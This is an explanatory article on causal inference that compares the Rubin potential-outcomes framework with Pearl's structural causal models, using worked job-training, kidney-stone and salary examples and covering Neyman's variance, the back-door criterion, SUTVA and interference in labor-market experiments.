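# Potential outcomes and the Rubin causal model compared with structural causal models

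## What is a potential outcome, and what is a causal effect?

The potential-outcomes framework, or Rubin causal model, is a theory of cause and effect widely used in statistics, economics, epidemiology and the social sciences. It defines the causal effect of a treatment as a comparison between the outcome a unit would have with the treatment and the outcome the same unit would have without it. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, the economist Guido Imbens (2020) counts it as one of the two main frameworks for causal questions, alongside the graphical approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

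A unit is the person, firm, plot of land or other thing, at a given time, to which someone might apply a treatment. The same person at two different times is therefore two units. Peng Ding, in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), gives the example of a person whose headache persists without aspirin and later goes away with it. We observe only one outcome for each of these two units, and the later headache might have gone away without the aspirin.

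A unit has A = 1 if it gets the treatment and A = 0 if it is in the control condition. Unit i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) under treatment and Yᵢ(0) under control, and its unit effect is the difference Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative, such as the effect of aspirin compared with no aspirin or with another pill. The notation also relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), under which one unit's outcome does not depend on other units' treatments and the treatment has no hidden versions that would change the outcome.

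Suppose six people could enter a job-training program. Y is each person's monthly earnings a year later, in hundreds of dollars. The covariate L, a characteristic that predates the treatment, is 1 for people who finished secondary school and 0 for the rest. The last column shows who enrolled.

| Unit | L | Y(0) | Y(1) | Y(1) − Y(0) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
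| 3 | 1 | 15 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 11 | 10 | −1 | 0 |

The program would raise unit 1's earnings by $600 a month and lower unit 6's by $100. No researcher ever has this table. The data look like this instead:

| Unit | L | Y(0) | Y(1) | Y(1) − Y(0) | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ? | 26 | ? | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | ? | 20 | ? | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | ? | ? | 0 |
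| 4 | 0 | ? | 17 | ? | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | ? | ? | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 11 | ? | ? | 0 |

The observed outcome is Y = A·Y(1) + (1 − A)·Y(0), so we observe Y(1) if the unit is treated (A = 1) and Y(0) if it is not (A = 0). Both outcomes are possible before the treatment, but afterward the one that did not occur is counterfactual. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

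This is why the framework treats causal inference as a missing-data problem. Stef van Buuren notes in the textbook section *Problem of causal inference* that at least half of the information needed to compute the unit effects is missing, and every row of the effect column is blank. As with any missing data, filling in the blanks requires asking why some potential outcomes are missing and others are not. The answer depends on how the units came to receive their treatments.

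Holland distinguished two ways around the problem. What he called the scientific solution assumes that a unit stays the same over time or that two units are alike. Someone who flicks a light switch and concludes that it turned on the light assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a moment before. A laboratory scientist may assume that two carefully prepared specimens would respond identically, and so treat one and leave the other alone. Such assumptions can be very plausible, but no observation can prove them, and they are hard to believe about people looking for work. The statistical solution estimates an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit.

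### Averages that a study can aim at

An estimand is the causal quantity a study sets out to learn, which the researcher states before choosing any method. The most common is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

the mean of the unit effects over the whole population. In the six-person example it is (6 + 4 + 2 + 5 + 2 − 1)/6 = 3, or $300 a month. The average effect on the treated,

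ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1],

covers only the units that received the treatment. Here those are units 1, 2 and 4, so the ATT is (6 + 4 + 5)/3 = 5. The two differ because the people who enrolled are the ones who had the most to gain; for the three who stayed out the average effect would have been 1. Neither number is the "real" effect. A government that wonders whether its program benefits the participants needs the ATT, a use that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, single out. A government that thinks of enrolling everybody needs the ATE.

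An effect conditional on covariates is the average effect among people who share a value of L. It is 4 for people who finished school and 2 for those who did not. The groups are equally large, so the ATE is 3.

Means have a property that makes the statistical solution possible. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The left side involves pairs of outcomes that are never observed together, while the right side contains two separate averages that a researcher can learn about from different units. This equality does not generally hold for medians. In the full table, the median of Y(1) is 17 and the median of Y(0) is 13.5, a difference of 3.5, but the median unit effect is 3.

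Holland warned that when effects vary a lot between units, the ATE may be irrelevant to the unit someone cares about, however well a study estimates it. For example, treatment would make unit 6 worse off, even though the average effect is +3.

### How units come to have their treatments

The obvious thing to do with the second table is to compare the people who enrolled with the people who did not. The first group earns 21 on average and the second 12, a difference of 9. That is three times the ATE and nearly twice the ATT. The excess has a simple source:

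E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = ATT + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]}.

The term in braces is the treated group's head start, the gap in average outcomes that would exist without the program. The enrollees would have averaged 16 without training and the others averaged 12, so the observed difference of 9 is the average effect of 5 on the enrollees plus a head start of 4. The head start would remain even if the treatment had the same effect on everyone, because it depends only on Y(0).

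Whether one group has a head start depends on the assignment mechanism, the process that decides which units get which treatment. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom the treatment is slightly harmful on average, with an ATE near −0.5. A perfect doctor, who knows every patient's unit effect, treats only those whom the treatment will not harm. This is better for the patients than assigning treatment at random, but the treated then do better than the untreated by 2.17 on average, so the comparison gives the wrong sign for the ATE. A clueless doctor who flips a coin for each patient gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true ATE.

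Real doctors fall somewhere in between, as kidney-stone records in the same book illustrate. Treatment 1 succeeded more often than treatment 0 among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, arises because the two treatments went to different mixes of patients. Treatment 1 went to 77% of the patients with large stones, who are harder to cure, but to only 24% of those with small stones. The ATE cannot reverse in this way, because it is the average of the effects for the two stone sizes, weighted by the number of patients with each, and must be positive if both effects are.

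Randomization gives the researcher control of the assignment mechanism. In a completely randomized experiment a lottery picks n₁ of the n units for treatment and leaves n₀ as controls. The potential outcomes are fixed numbers; the only random thing is who gets what. Each unit has the same chance n₁/n of treatment, so the expected value of the treated group's mean is

E[(1/n₁) Σ AᵢYᵢ(1)] = (1/n₁) Σ (n₁/n) Yᵢ(1) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(1),

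which is the average of Y(1) over all the units, treated or not. The same steps for the control group give the average of Y(0). Subtract one from the other, and the expected difference in means is the ATE. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased.

The argument holds for any distribution of outcomes and does not require that effects be equal. It concerns the average over all the draws the lottery could make, and guarantees little about a single draw. In the example, the lottery can pick three of the six people in 20 ways. The difference in means ranges from −4 to 10 across these draws, with an average of exactly 3. One of the draws picks units 1, 2 and 4 and gives a difference of 9, the same as self-selection gave.

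When treatment was not randomly assigned, researchers usually look for covariates, L, that let them assume treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among units with the same L. This assumption is called ignorability.

### Neyman's variance

In 1923, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how far the result of a single experiment is likely to be from the true value. He published this in a journal of agricultural science, and Dorota Dabrowska and Terry Speed later translated the relevant pages as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman wanted to compare crop varieties on a field of many plots. He pictured one urn for each variety, and in each urn one ball per plot, marked with the "potential yield" of that variety on that plot. When someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all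 the others, so only one potential yield can be observed for each plot. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986.

For two treatments, the variance of the difference in means over all possible draws of the lottery is

V = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/n,

where S₁² and S₀² are the variances of Y(1) and Y(0) over all n units and S_τ² is the variance of the unit effects. In the six-person example these are 32.8, 14 and 6.4, so V is 10.93 + 4.67 − 1.07 = 14.53, and a typical miss is about 3.8, or $380 a month. Six people are far too few.

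A researcher can estimate the first two terms from the spread of outcomes within the treated group and within the control group. The third term depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) go together in the same unit, and no data bear on that. The usual estimator, which carries Neyman's name, leaves the term out:

V̂ = s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀,

with s₁² and s₀² the sample variances in the two groups. A variance cannot be negative, so dropping the subtracted term makes the estimate too large on average, by S_τ²/n, unless the treatment has the same effect on every unit. This is what makes the estimator conservative. In the example it averages 15.6 over the 20 draws, against a true 14.53. "On average" is a real qualification, since for the draw of units 1, 2 and 4 it comes to only 9.3.

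Neyman wrote the formula with r, the correlation between the potential yields of two varieties on the same plot. He saw no way to estimate r directly, so he advised setting it to 1, the value that makes the variance largest. In the example, this gives 14.9, slightly tighter than the modern version.

It seems odd that V should shrink as effects become more varied. The correlation explains it. Suppose the lottery happens to put units with high Y(1) in the treated group. If those units also have high Y(0), the control group has lost its best members, and the two errors push the difference the same way. If they have low Y(0), the control group's mean rises as well and the errors partly cancel. Ding checked this on 100 simulated units, 60 of them treated, by keeping the same values of Y(1) and Y(0) and changing only which went with which:

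| Pairing of Y(1) and Y(0) | True variance | Average estimate | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effect for every unit | 0.036 | 0.036 | 94.7% |
| High Y(1) with low Y(0) | 0.007 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Random | 0.020 | 0.036 | 98.9% |

The estimate is the same for all three populations because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The confidence interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors to either side of the difference in means, and it contains the true average effect at least about 95% of the time. In data from a randomized job-training experiment that Ding analyzes, the difference in yearly earnings is $1,794 with a standard error of $671, so the interval runs from roughly $480 to $3,110.

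An interval that is too wide is usually harmless, but Ding points out that when the outcome is a side effect, it may hide a harm that the experiment did detect. Statisticians can narrow the interval because the separate data on Y(1) and Y(0) put a lower limit on S_τ², and *Tightening Causal Bounds via Covariate-Aware Optimal Transport* (2025) uses covariates to raise that limit. Ding reports that such refinements are rarely used, partly because any regression program can compute V̂. *Simple Standard Errors for Complicated (Quasi-)Experimental Designs* (2026) gives a more principled reason to use Neyman's estimator, proving that it is the best of its mathematical class for a Bayesian who expects effects to vary little and has no reason to expect more variation between some pairs of units than others.

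The excess also depends on the estimand. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, note that V̂ is unbiased if the units are a random sample from a very large population and the target is the ATE in that population. Random sampling then adds exactly the variance that the missing term would have subtracted.

### Where the framework and its name came from

For decades Neyman's notation was used only in the design of experiments. When Holland searched the literature in 1986, the earliest explicit version of the idea he could find was in a paper that Neyman read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. That paper started a quarrel with Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, over which hypothesis an experiment should test. Fisher's hypothesis was that the treatment makes no difference to any plot, while Neyman's was that it makes no difference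 on average, which allows for gains on some plots and losses on others. The quarrel is hard to state without potential outcomes, but by Holland's account Fisher never dealt with them directly.

Imbens finds separate forerunners of the framework in the economic models of supply and demand by Jan Tinbergen (1930) and Trygve Haavelmo (1943). A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would purchase at each possible price. These quantities are potential outcomes, and on any day we observe only one of them, at the market price.

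Donald Rubin extended potential outcomes to nonrandomized studies. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies* (1972), a report for the Educational Testing Service, he concluded that researchers should randomize whenever possible, but that carefully controlled nonrandomized data are a reasonable and necessary resource in many cases. Later writers cite the journal article that followed, *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), as the founding text. Potential outcomes now defined the effect in any study, randomized or not, and randomization became one assignment mechanism among many. In 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins applied the framework to treatments that continue over time, such as a drug whose dose a doctor adjusts at each visit based on earlier results.

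Imbens credits Holland's article of the same year with the term "Rubin causal model", though Holland himself wrote "Rubin's model" and added that Rubin would trace the ideas back to Fisher. Other authors call it the "Neyman–Rubin model", and Ding prefers "potential outcomes framework". Holland also restricted causes to things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment, a restriction that is still disputed.

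Pearl's structural causal models, a rival formalism, start with one equation for each variable and a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. The potential outcome Y(a) follows from the model.

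## How does a structural causal model define the same effect?

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved error term. Wang and colleagues write three equations for a job-training program:

L = f₁(e₁)

A = f₂(L, e₂)

Y = f₃(L, A, e₃)

As before, L is whether a person finished school, A is whether they enrolled in training and Y is their later earnings. Schooling has no causes inside the model, so it depends only on e₁, which stands for outside influences such as family background. The second equation determines who enrolls from schooling and e₂, which covers everything else that affects the decision. The third determines earnings from schooling, training and e₃, which includes health, talent and luck. The functions can have any shape. A person's three error terms determine their L,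 A and Y, so people differ in these variables only because their error terms differ.

These look like regression equations, but a regression only describes how variables are associated in the data. A structural equation also describes what would happen if someone intervened, and it works in only one direction. Training can change earnings, but a windfall that raised someone's earnings would not change whether they had enrolled in the training.

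### Replacing one equation

Suppose a government decides everyone's enrollment itself. Pearl writes do(a) for setting the treatment to a. To represent this, we delete the equation for A and put a constant in its place:

L = f₁(e₁)

A = a

Y = f₃(L, a, e₃)

L keeps the value it had, because its equation has not changed. A no longer depends on L or e₂. We then recompute Y from the person's own L and e₃, with a in place of the treatment they chose. The result is the potential outcome,

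Y(a) = f₃(L, a, e₃).

The unit effect is f₃(L, 1, e₃) − f₃(L, 0, e₃), and the ATE is its mean over the population. Pearl's framework computes the two potential outcomes in this difference from the function f₃, whereas Rubin's takes them as its starting point.

The six people from the job-training example fit into such a model. One equation that reproduces their earnings, in hundreds of dollars a month, is

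Y = 11 + 6L + (2 + 2L)A + u + vA.

Here e₃ is a pair of numbers (u, v), where u is how far a person's earnings without training are above the average for people with the same schooling, and v is how far their gain from training is above the average gain.

| Unit | L | u | v | Y under do(0) | Y under do(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 15 | 17 |
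| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 11 | 10 |

The last two columns are the Y(0) and Y(1) of the original table, so the ATE is again 3.

This calculation assumes autonomy (also called modularity or invariance), which means that replacing one variable's equation leaves the other equations and everyone's error terms unchanged. Autonomy can fail, for example when a treatment changes how patients behave or how the outcome is measured, as Wang and colleagues mention. In the job-training case, people whom an agency forces into a course may put in less effort than volunteers. The third equation would then be wrong for a compulsory program, even if it was right for volunteers.

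Autonomy also partly replaces the consistency assumption in Rubin's framework, which is that a unit's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under the treatment it received. In an SCM this equality follows from the algebra, because if a person chooses A = 1, the third equation gives f₃(L, 1, e₃), which is Y(1) by definition. But we still have to assume autonomy, meaning that the same function applies when an outsider sets the treatment.

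Potential outcomes can also be translated into equations. Each error term becomes the complete list of values its variable would take under different values of its direct causes. Schooling has no causes in the model, so e₁ is L. For enrollment, e₂ is the pair A(0) and A(1), which records whether the person would enroll without having finished school and whether they would enroll after finishing it. For earnings, e₃ has four entries, Y(l, a), one for each combination of schooling and training. The function f₃ returns the entry that matches the person's L and A.

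The original table contains only two of unit 1's four potential outcomes, Y(1, 0) = 20 and Y(1, 1) = 26. The other two are what this person would have earned without finishing school. The SCM implies values for them because we can replace its equation for schooling as well as the one for enrollment. A researcher who works with potential outcomes can leave those two values undefined, and this difference matters for any claim that the two frameworks are equivalent.

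### The graph

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) records only which variables appear in which equations. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from L to A, from L to Y and from A to Y. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The diagram omits error terms if they are independent of one another. If two error terms share a source, a two-headed arrow usually connects their variables.

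An arrow allows for an effect of any size, so the strong assumptions are in the missing arrows. Removing the arrow from L to Y, for example, would mean assuming that schooling affects earnings only through enrollment. Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, objects to the phrase "DAG approach" for this reason. In his view, the approach is the structural model, and the graph is a qualitative abstraction of it.

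On the graph, do(a) erases every arrow into A, and the association that remains between A and Y is the effect. Observational data come from the original graph, which still has those arrows. Estimating the effect from such data therefore requires a way to trace the association those arrows create, so that it can be removed.

A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. At each variable along the way, the arrows form one of three patterns:

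| Pattern | Example | Without adjustment | After adjusting for the middle variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | training → skill → earnings | open | blocked |
| Fork | training ← schooling → earnings | open | blocked |
| Collider | schooling → training ← motivation | blocked | open |

Adjusting for a variable means comparing only units that share its value. Training affects earnings partly by building skill (a chain), so comparing only equally skilled people hides that part of the effect. Schooling influences both training and earnings (a fork), which creates an association between them, and comparing people with the same schooling removes it.

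Colliders are less intuitive, because adjusting for one can make its unrelated causes related. Suppose the program admits people who either finished school or impress an interviewer with their motivation, and the two traits are unrelated in the population. Among those admitted, anybody who did not finish school must be motivated, so the traits are negatively related in this group, although neither affects the other. Pearl calls this "explaining away", since learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely. Adjusting for a consequence of a collider, such as a certificate the program awards, also opens the path.

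A single blocked point blocks the whole path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the graph implies that they are independent given the variables we adjusted for. Pearl calls this d-separation.

### The back-door criterion

A back-door path from A to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into A. The job-training graph has only one, A ← L → Y. A set of covariates L satisfies the back-door criterion if

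1. no variable in L is a descendant of A, meaning something that A affects directly or indirectly, and
2. L blocks every back-door path from A to Y.

If both conditions hold, the adjustment formula gives the mean potential outcome:

E[Y(a)] = Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l] · P(L = l).

The formula also requires both treated and untreated units at every value of L, a condition called overlap. The ATE is the formula's value at a = 1 minus its value at a = 0.

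To see where this comes from, write the probability of the data as a product with one factor for each equation:

P(L, A, Y) = P(L) · P(A | L) · P(Y | L, A).

Under do(a), the middle factor, P(A = a | L = l), drops out because the treatment no longer depends on L. Autonomy means the other two factors stay the same. Averaging over L then gives the adjustment formula, which weights the conditional means E[Y | A = a, L = l] for both treatment groups by P(L = l), the mix of covariates in the whole population. An ordinary comparison of treated and untreated units weights the same means by P(L = l | A = a), the mix in each treatment group.

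The weights explain the reversal in the kidney-stone records. Treatment 1 did better for each stone size but worse overall because it went mostly to patients with large stones. With the population weights, the success rates are about 83% for treatment 1 and 78% for treatment 0, a difference of about 5 percentage points. This difference is the ATE if stone size is the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

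The formula is much older than the graphs. Early epidemiologists called it direct standardization, which dates to 1844, and Robins generalized it to sequences of treatments in 1986. Pearl contributed a criterion for choosing which variables to adjust for. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) uses the example of a college degree's effect on earnings. Socioeconomic background influences both graduation and earnings, and adjusting for it satisfies the criterion. Having a white-collar job also predicts earnings, but it is a descendant of the degree, so it violates the first condition. Adjusting for it would hide any part of the effect that works through getting a better job. If an unmeasured trait such as ambition affects both the job and earnings, the job is also a collider, and adjusting for it creates a spurious association.

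When no set of measured variables satisfies the criterion, a more general method called do-calculus sometimes still finds the effect.

### Independent errors and two meanings of "SCM"

The adjustment formula fails for the six people. Among those who finished school, the enrollees earn 23 on average and the one who stayed out earns 15, a difference of 8. Among those who didn't, the difference is 17 − 10.5 = 6.5. The two groups are equally large, so the adjusted estimate is 7.25, which is better than the raw difference of 9 but still far from the true ATE of 3.

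The reason is that the error terms e₂ and e₃ are related, since people enrolled partly because they had more to gain. The values of v are 2, 0 and 3 for the enrollees and −2, 0 and −3 for the others. Comparing people with equal schooling does not remove the relation between e₂ and e₃. A correct graph would have a two-headed arrow between A and Y, which is a back-door path that L cannot block.

The equations still define every potential outcome and the ATE, but they don't include the assumption that the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are jointly independent. Authors use "structural causal model" both for the equations alone and for the equations with independent errors, and Wang and colleagues find both definitions in Pearl's textbook, *Causality*. The difference is easy to miss because statisticians routinely assume independent errors in regressions, where the assumption is fairly mild. In a causal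 model the assumption is much stronger, and parts of it cannot be tested by any experiment.

### The ladder of causation

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie sort causal questions into three levels, which they call the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association, which includes questions such as how often people who take aspirin lose their headache. The second is intervention, such as how many people would lose their headache if we gave everybody aspirin. The third is counterfactual, and concerns what would have happened to somebody given what did happen. For example, if Joe took an aspirin and his headache went away, we can ask whether it would have gone away without the aspirin.

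Wang and colleagues use a bet to distinguish the second level from the third. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Guessing heads wins as often as guessing tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that the coin landed on tails, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

Potential outcomes fit on the same ladder. The ATE is on the second rung, and a randomized experiment can estimate it. Most questions about how one person's Y(1) and Y(0) relate to each other are on the third. Imbens would have liked a fourth rung for questions that begin with an outcome and ask for its causes, such as why Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

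### Alice's salary

With a fully specified SCM, we can answer third-level questions in three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of Alice, who has a high-school degree, six years of experience and a salary of $81,000, and ask what she would earn if she had a college degree.

Let A be 1 for people with a college degree and 0 for those without, M years of experience and Y salary. Merrouche and Wuillemin, in *The Effect of Education and Experience on Salary (p251)*, a worked version of the example in software, use the equations

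M = 10 − 4A + e_M

Y = 65,000 + 2,500M + 5,000A + e_Y.

In the abduction step, we infer Alice's error terms from what we know about her. She has no degree, so the first equation predicts 10 years of experience. She has 6, so e_M = −4. The second equation predicts a salary of 65,000 + 2,500 × 6 = $80,000, which is $1,000 below her actual salary, so e_Y = 1,000.

Action sets A to 1 and leaves the rest of the model alone.

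Prediction recomputes everything that depends on A, using Alice's own error terms. Her experience is now 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 years, and her salary is

65,000 + 2,500 × 2 + 5,000 + 1,000 = 76,000.

The degree would lower her annual salary by $5,000. It adds $5,000 directly, but it takes away four years of experience worth $2,500 each. Merrouche and Wuillemin give their Alice eight years of experience and a salary of $86,000, and find the same loss. When they also hold her experience at eight years, she gains $5,000. An analyst who adjusted for experience would likewise find a gain instead of a loss, because experience is a descendant of the degree.

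Often the data do not determine the error terms exactly, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them. Sometimes no values fit the data. The software returns no answer for two of the six employees in the example, because their salaries are slightly lower than the equations allow when e_Y cannot be negative.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that the same three steps apply at every level of the ladder of causation. When there is no evidence about a particular unit, the abduction step is empty and the procedure answers a question about intervention. When there is also no action, it answers a question about association.

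### Is her residual the same in both worlds?

Imbens objects to carrying e_M and e_Y over from one world to the other. If we start from potential outcomes, Alice has one residual without the degree and another with it, and the calculation assumes that they are equal. In the equation for the six trainees, the same assumption would mean setting v to zero for everybody.

Imbens has a standard economic reason to doubt the assumption of equal residuals. People with a degree do jobs that reward different skills, so someone who is unusually productive among college graduates might be quite ordinary among high-school graduates. Roy's 1951 model of occupational choice is built on this kind of comparative advantage. Imbens accepts that economists sometimes assume equal residuals or something similar, but he objects that the book introduces this assumption together with linearity, although the two are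 separate.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, constructs two models that no trial can tell apart. In an imaginary randomized trial, patients receive a dose a between 0 and 10, and their average health at that dose is m(a) = 10 sin(πa/14). Individual health varies around this average with a standard normal error e. In the first model, health is Y = m(A) + e at every dose. In the second, the error changes sign for doses above 5, so that Y = m(A) − e at those doses. Because the error's distribution is symmetric around zero, both models predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose.

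Suppose a patient received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. The average at that dose is 7.82, so this patient's e is −2.82. At a dose of 6, where the average is 9.75, the first model implies that the patient would have scored 6.93, and the second implies 12.57. De Lara also builds a model between the two, in which the residuals at different doses are only partly correlated. If their correlation is r, the best guess for the patient's score at a dose of 6 is 9.75 − 2.82r. Neyman could not estimate this same kind of correlation from his crop yields.

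The same change can be made in Alice's example. Suppose e_M is symmetric around zero and switches sign for people with a degree. Alice would then have 10 − 4 + 4 = 10 years of experience and earn $96,000. Any data set or experiment on education and salaries that fits the first version fits this one equally well.

The $76,000 figure assumes that Alice's residual would be the same with or without college, which the data cannot support. It is hard to believe that somebody four years behind other high-school graduates would have been four years ahead of other college graduates, but smaller differences between the residuals are entirely plausible. This objection applies to these equations and not to all SCMs, since an SCM can give a person different residuals under different treatments. Such a model would usually yield a range of possible salaries for Alice instead of a single figure.

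The average effect is −$5,000 in both versions, but the individual effects are distributed differently. With equal residuals, the degree costs everyone $5,000. With reversed residuals, it benefits anyone whose experience without a degree would have been more than a year below average. De Lara therefore proposes that analysts state their choice about individuals separately from the assumptions that experiments can test.

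## What does SUTVA assume, and what can be done when it fails?

When we write Y(1) for what a person would earn with training, we assume that there is only one such number. But the person might earn less if the program also trained everyone else who wants the same jobs, or more if taught by the better of two instructors. The stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which Rubin introduced in 1980, rules out both possibilities. The first is an example of interference, and the second of hidden versions of the treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) report in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* that Rubin traced the assumption of no interference to David Cox (1958) and the assumption of no hidden versions to Neyman's 1935 paper.

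Rubin's formulation also includes consistency, the assumption that Y = Y(a) for a unit with A = a. Many authors keep consistency separate from the absence of hidden versions of treatment, because consistency links potential outcomes to data, while the other assumption compares potential outcomes with each other. VanderWeele and Hernan write Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a. Hidden versions don't matter if Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every unit and every pair of versions. If surgeon 1 would cure a patient and surgeon 2 would not, Y(1) has no single value for that patient. Consistency can still hold in a more detailed form, in which a patient of surgeon 1 has the outcome Y(1, surgeon 1). Consistency can also fail when all the versions agree, for example if people respond differently to a treatment they did not choose.

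Assuming no interference greatly reduces the number of potential outcomes. If each of 20 job seekers may or may not get coaching, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments. If anyone's coaching can affect anyone's prospects, each person has a potential outcome for every assignment, and an experiment reveals only one of them. Without interference, each person has two potential outcomes. Giving the same unit several treatments also multiplies its potential outcomes, but does not violate SUTVA. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, point out that if interference were completely arbitrary, every assignment would expose each unit to something unique, and the experiment could not meaningfully estimate the average effect of any exposure.

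Randomization does not solve this. Suppose the 20 people compete for ten vacancies, and employers hire coached applicants first and fill any remaining places by lot. A researcher coaches ten people at random. All ten find jobs and the other ten do not, a difference of 100 percentage points. But ten people would also have found jobs if the researcher had coached nobody or everybody. Random assignment made the two groups comparable beforehand, but coaching one group then reduced the other group's chances of being hired.

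### Interference within groups

The usual remedy is to assume that interference is limited. Under partial interference, units affect each other only within separate groups, such as towns or households. If the 20 job seekers live in four towns of five, each person has 2⁵ = 32 potential outcomes. Stratified interference adds the assumption that only the number of treated neighbors matters, not which ones, which reduces the potential outcomes per person to 2 × 5 = 10. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* (2024), a trial in Honduras, makes both assumptions about villages. They are plausible for health advice that spreads by word of mouth, though stratified interference treats a respected midwife as no more influential than any other villager.

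Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for groups of this kind in 2008. Let Ȳ(a; p) be the average outcome of units with treatment a in groups where a share p gets the treatment. The table compares these groups with groups where nobody gets it, and applies the definitions to the market with ten vacancies, where p = 1/2.

| Effect | Definition | Effect of coaching half the market |
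|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ȳ(1; p) − Ȳ(0; p) | 100 − 0 = 100 points |
| Indirect | Ȳ(0; p) − Ȳ(0; 0) | 0 − 50 = −50 points |
| Total | Ȳ(1; p) − Ȳ(0; 0) | 100 − 50 = 50 points |
| Overall | p·Ȳ(1; p) + (1 − p)·Ȳ(0; p) − Ȳ(0; 0) | 50 − 50 = 0 points |

The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A job seeker deciding whether to accept coaching cares about the direct effect, while a government paying for it should care about the overall effect. With vaccines, the indirect effect is usually beneficial rather than harmful, since vaccinated people protect their neighbors. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (2025) extends the four definitions to the numbers of cases or deaths that a vaccination campaign prevented or could have prevented.

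An experiment that randomizes only within groups estimates the direct effect. The other three effects require a comparison between groups with different shares of treated units, and those groups may differ in other ways, for example because governments start programs where unemployment is high. Two-stage randomization deals with this by randomly assigning each group a share to be treated, then randomly choosing that share of its members for treatment.

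*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports such an experiment on French graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local labor markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, a lottery determined which area would offer private job-placement help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible job seekers. A second lottery chose the individuals. Most of the analysis covers the 11,806 survey respondents who did not report having a job at the start.

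After eight months, people who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who had not. But those who had not been offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas without the program. The total effect was about 0.4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An ordinary randomized experiment would have measured only the 2.5-point gain, and the program would have looked like a success. That gain had disappeared by 12 months.

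The evidence of displacement is only suggestive for the sample as a whole, because the loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level. If assisted job seekers displace others, the loss should also grow with the share assisted, but the researchers could not detect this. They had little power to do so, because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% therefore affected less than a tenth of all young job seekers. The losses were also concentrated among men, which nobody had predicted. The theory did predict larger losses where jobs were scarce, and the evidence of displacement is stronger there. A 2013 brief by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized evaluations, reports a loss of 7.7 points in extremely competitive job markets.

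Even this design relied on assumptions about who could affect whom. Crépon and colleagues assumed that job seekers in different areas did not compete, although 17% of eligible young people who found work moved to get it. They had no data on displaced workers who were ineligible for the program. Only 35% of those offered help enrolled. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers had to assume that displacement does the same harm, on average, to people who would accept help as to people who would refuse it.

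### Exposure mappings

Friendships and trade rarely divide people into separate groups. Aronow and Samii therefore use an exposure mapping, a function that reduces the treatments of all units to the few features that matter for one unit. In a social network, a simple mapping might record whether a person got the treatment and whether at least one friend did. This gives four exposures, and so four potential outcomes per person, however large the network. SUTVA corresponds to a mapping that records only the person's own treatment.

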